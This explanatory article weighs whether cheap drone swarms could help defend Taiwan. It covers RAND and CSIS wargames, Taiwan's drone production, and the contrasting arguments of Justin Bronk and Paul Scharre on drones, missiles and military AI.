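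Unlike Ukraine's cheap drones, these flew at nearly the speed of sound, looked like F-35 fighters on radar and organized themselves with little human control. RAND also assumed that each drone stayed within 10 kilometers of the next. It studied eight types of radio and concluded that the network would survive even heavy jamming over that distance. Some officials judging an Air Force game were skeptical, and Ochmanek recalled one asking who would control hundreds of drones.

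Covering a stretch of the strait 170 kilometers wide and 400 long takes about 680 drones spaced 10 kilometers apart. A force of 1,000 could lose 320 before gaps appeared. But if each drone could stay up for only three hours, keeping 680 in the air would take more than 5,400 flights a day. Whether this coverage lasts through an invasion depends heavily on how long the drones can fly and how many survive.

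In the Air Force's own 2020 game, a drone network was also credited with helping to defeat the invasion, although later reports called the victory "pyrrhic" because of the losses. Ochmanek acknowledged that the United States had not solved the missile threat to its air bases. In the CSIS game, American forces likewise needed bases in Japan, and missiles from aircraft and submarines did most of the damage to the Chinese fleet.

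The players and modelers behind these results had to assume how well untested networks and weapons would work. A different assumption about jamming could reverse the outcome, so none of the results is a forecast.

### Could Taiwan build it in time?

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that Taiwan can make 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year. Ukraine's army received nearly that many FPV drones alone every day in 2025. Taiwan's government aims to reach 180,000 a year by 2028. Taiwanese companies avoid Chinese parts, which raises their costs. Most of a proposed special defense budget would go to American weapons.

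American production may not fill the gap. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* estimates that the United States and Taiwan need to produce hundreds of thousands of small, expendable drones. It also puts Taiwan's backlog of undelivered American weapons at about $32 billion.

Wes Hutto, who teaches strategy at a US Air Force school, raises a more basic objection in a piece published by the Modern War Institute. He calls the plan "creative and brilliant" as an operation but doubts that Taiwan will adopt it. Its armed forces value fighters and submarines partly as symbols of a sovereign state, and its main political parties disagree about how dangerous China is. Many Taiwanese also remember military rule and may not want to turn the island into an armed camp. Hutto concludes that Taiwan will still need the United States.

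His objection is a good reason to doubt that Taiwan will have a full four-layer defense soon, but it is less relevant to whether a partial one would help. Taiwan could buy FPVs for its beaches without giving up its fighters, and the evidence from Ukraine is strongest for FPVs.

### Bronk's case against relying on cheap drones

Justin Bronk, who studies airpower at RUSI, argues in *America's Drone Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that the United States would make a serious mistake by building its forces around cheap drones. He agrees that small drones have changed infantry combat and that the U.S. Army is behind in using and stopping them. But a war with China would take place mostly in the air and at sea, thousands of kilometers from American bases.

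Even America's best fighters have a combat radius of only about 560 to 970 kilometers, so to cover that distance they need tanker aircraft, which would have to fly dangerously close to Chinese missiles. An FPV drone on a 24-kilometer cable can't reach that far, and it can't shoot down a fast jet or a ballistic missile.

Drones that could help would no longer be cheap. Bronk expects the more capable uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighters to cost $20 million to $30 million each. Simpler one-way drones with enough range and performance would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and the links and computers for swarming would add to that. He argues that the United States already has cruise missiles and decoys that do similar jobs, but too few of them.

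Bronk also points out that China, which has the world's largest drone industry, is spending heavily on crewed aircraft, warships and missiles. He expects China to have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030. The U.S. Air Force bought only 48 F-35As in 2025.

He is less convincing about Ukraine itself. He attributes its loss of key positions in 2024 and 2025 mainly to Russian glide bombs of 500 to 3,000 kilograms. The bombs probably explain much of what happened at fortified places such as Chasiv Yar, but at Pokrovsk the Institute for the Study of War considered attacks on supply routes more important.

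### Scharre's case that the American advantage is shrinking

Six months later, after the first phase of the war with Iran, Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that cheap drones and AI are eroding the technological lead on which the American military has relied for decades. Both technologies are too widely available for one country to keep to itself.

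Scharre's main evidence is that American forces made more than 13,000 strikes on Iran and controlled the sky, but Iran still hit bases, radars and at least eight American aircraft. It destroyed an E-3 radar plane worth $300 million, which left the United States with only 15. He also estimates that the war used up about half of America's Patriot missiles and 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, leaving fewer for a war in Asia.

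But by his own account, missiles hit the E-3 and five tanker aircraft. These losses show that American bases are vulnerable, which supports Bronk's worry about China's missiles at least as well as it supports a warning about cheap drones.

Scharre argues that Chinese AI models are only a few months behind American ones, so the advantage depends on which military learns to use them first. In Iran, the United States used AI to rank targets and plan strikes while aircraft were in flight. Scharre expects rivals to have similar tools within months. He would restrict China's access to advanced chips, because running AI at scale takes computing power, but he expects this to delay China rather than give the United States a permanent lead.

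Scharre draws a comparison with the aircraft carrier, which Britain pioneered. Britain fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it gave control of naval aviation to the air force. He fears that the American services will make a similar mistake by protecting traditional jobs. The U.S. Navy, for instance, turned its planned stealthy carrier drone into a tanker, giving up a strike aircraft with much longer range.

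### Where the two arguments conflict

Bronk and Scharre agree on more than their essays' titles suggest. Both think American bases are vulnerable, missile stocks are too small and the Army is behind on drones. Scharre wants a long-range carrier drone, which would address the weakness Bronk finds in American fighters. Neither believes that quadcopters like those used in the Donbas could defend Taiwan if launched from Guam.

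Bronk and Scharre disagree about what the United States should worry about most. Bronk wants to fund missiles, fighters, bombers and submarines first, because he thinks China is overtaking America in those areas. Scharre thinks a force that keeps buying small numbers of expensive weapons will lose its advantage anyway, and he expects swarms of thousands of drones to hunt moving targets and overwhelm defenses.

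At current spending, cheap drones take little money from other weapons. The Pentagon has committed just over $1 billion to produce 340,000 of them by 2027, about the price of three F-47 fighters. Horowitz and Kahn put cheap precision weapons at less than 0.5 percent of the American defense budget. Canceling all of them would do little to close the gaps Bronk describes. His warning would matter more if the military began giving up aircraft or missiles for drones that can't reach the fight.

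The disagreement depends partly on the cost of more capable drones, which nobody knows yet. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* takes a middle position, that drones will be central to defeating an invasion but will need more range, more autonomy and better sensors than Ukraine's. Scharre's swarms become affordable if factories can build such a drone for $50,000, but at $500,000 it would differ little from the missiles that Bronk wants to buy. Ukraine's FP-1 shows that a fairly simple drone can have the range to fly missions from Okinawa, but it mostly attacks refineries, which don't move or carry their own air defenses.
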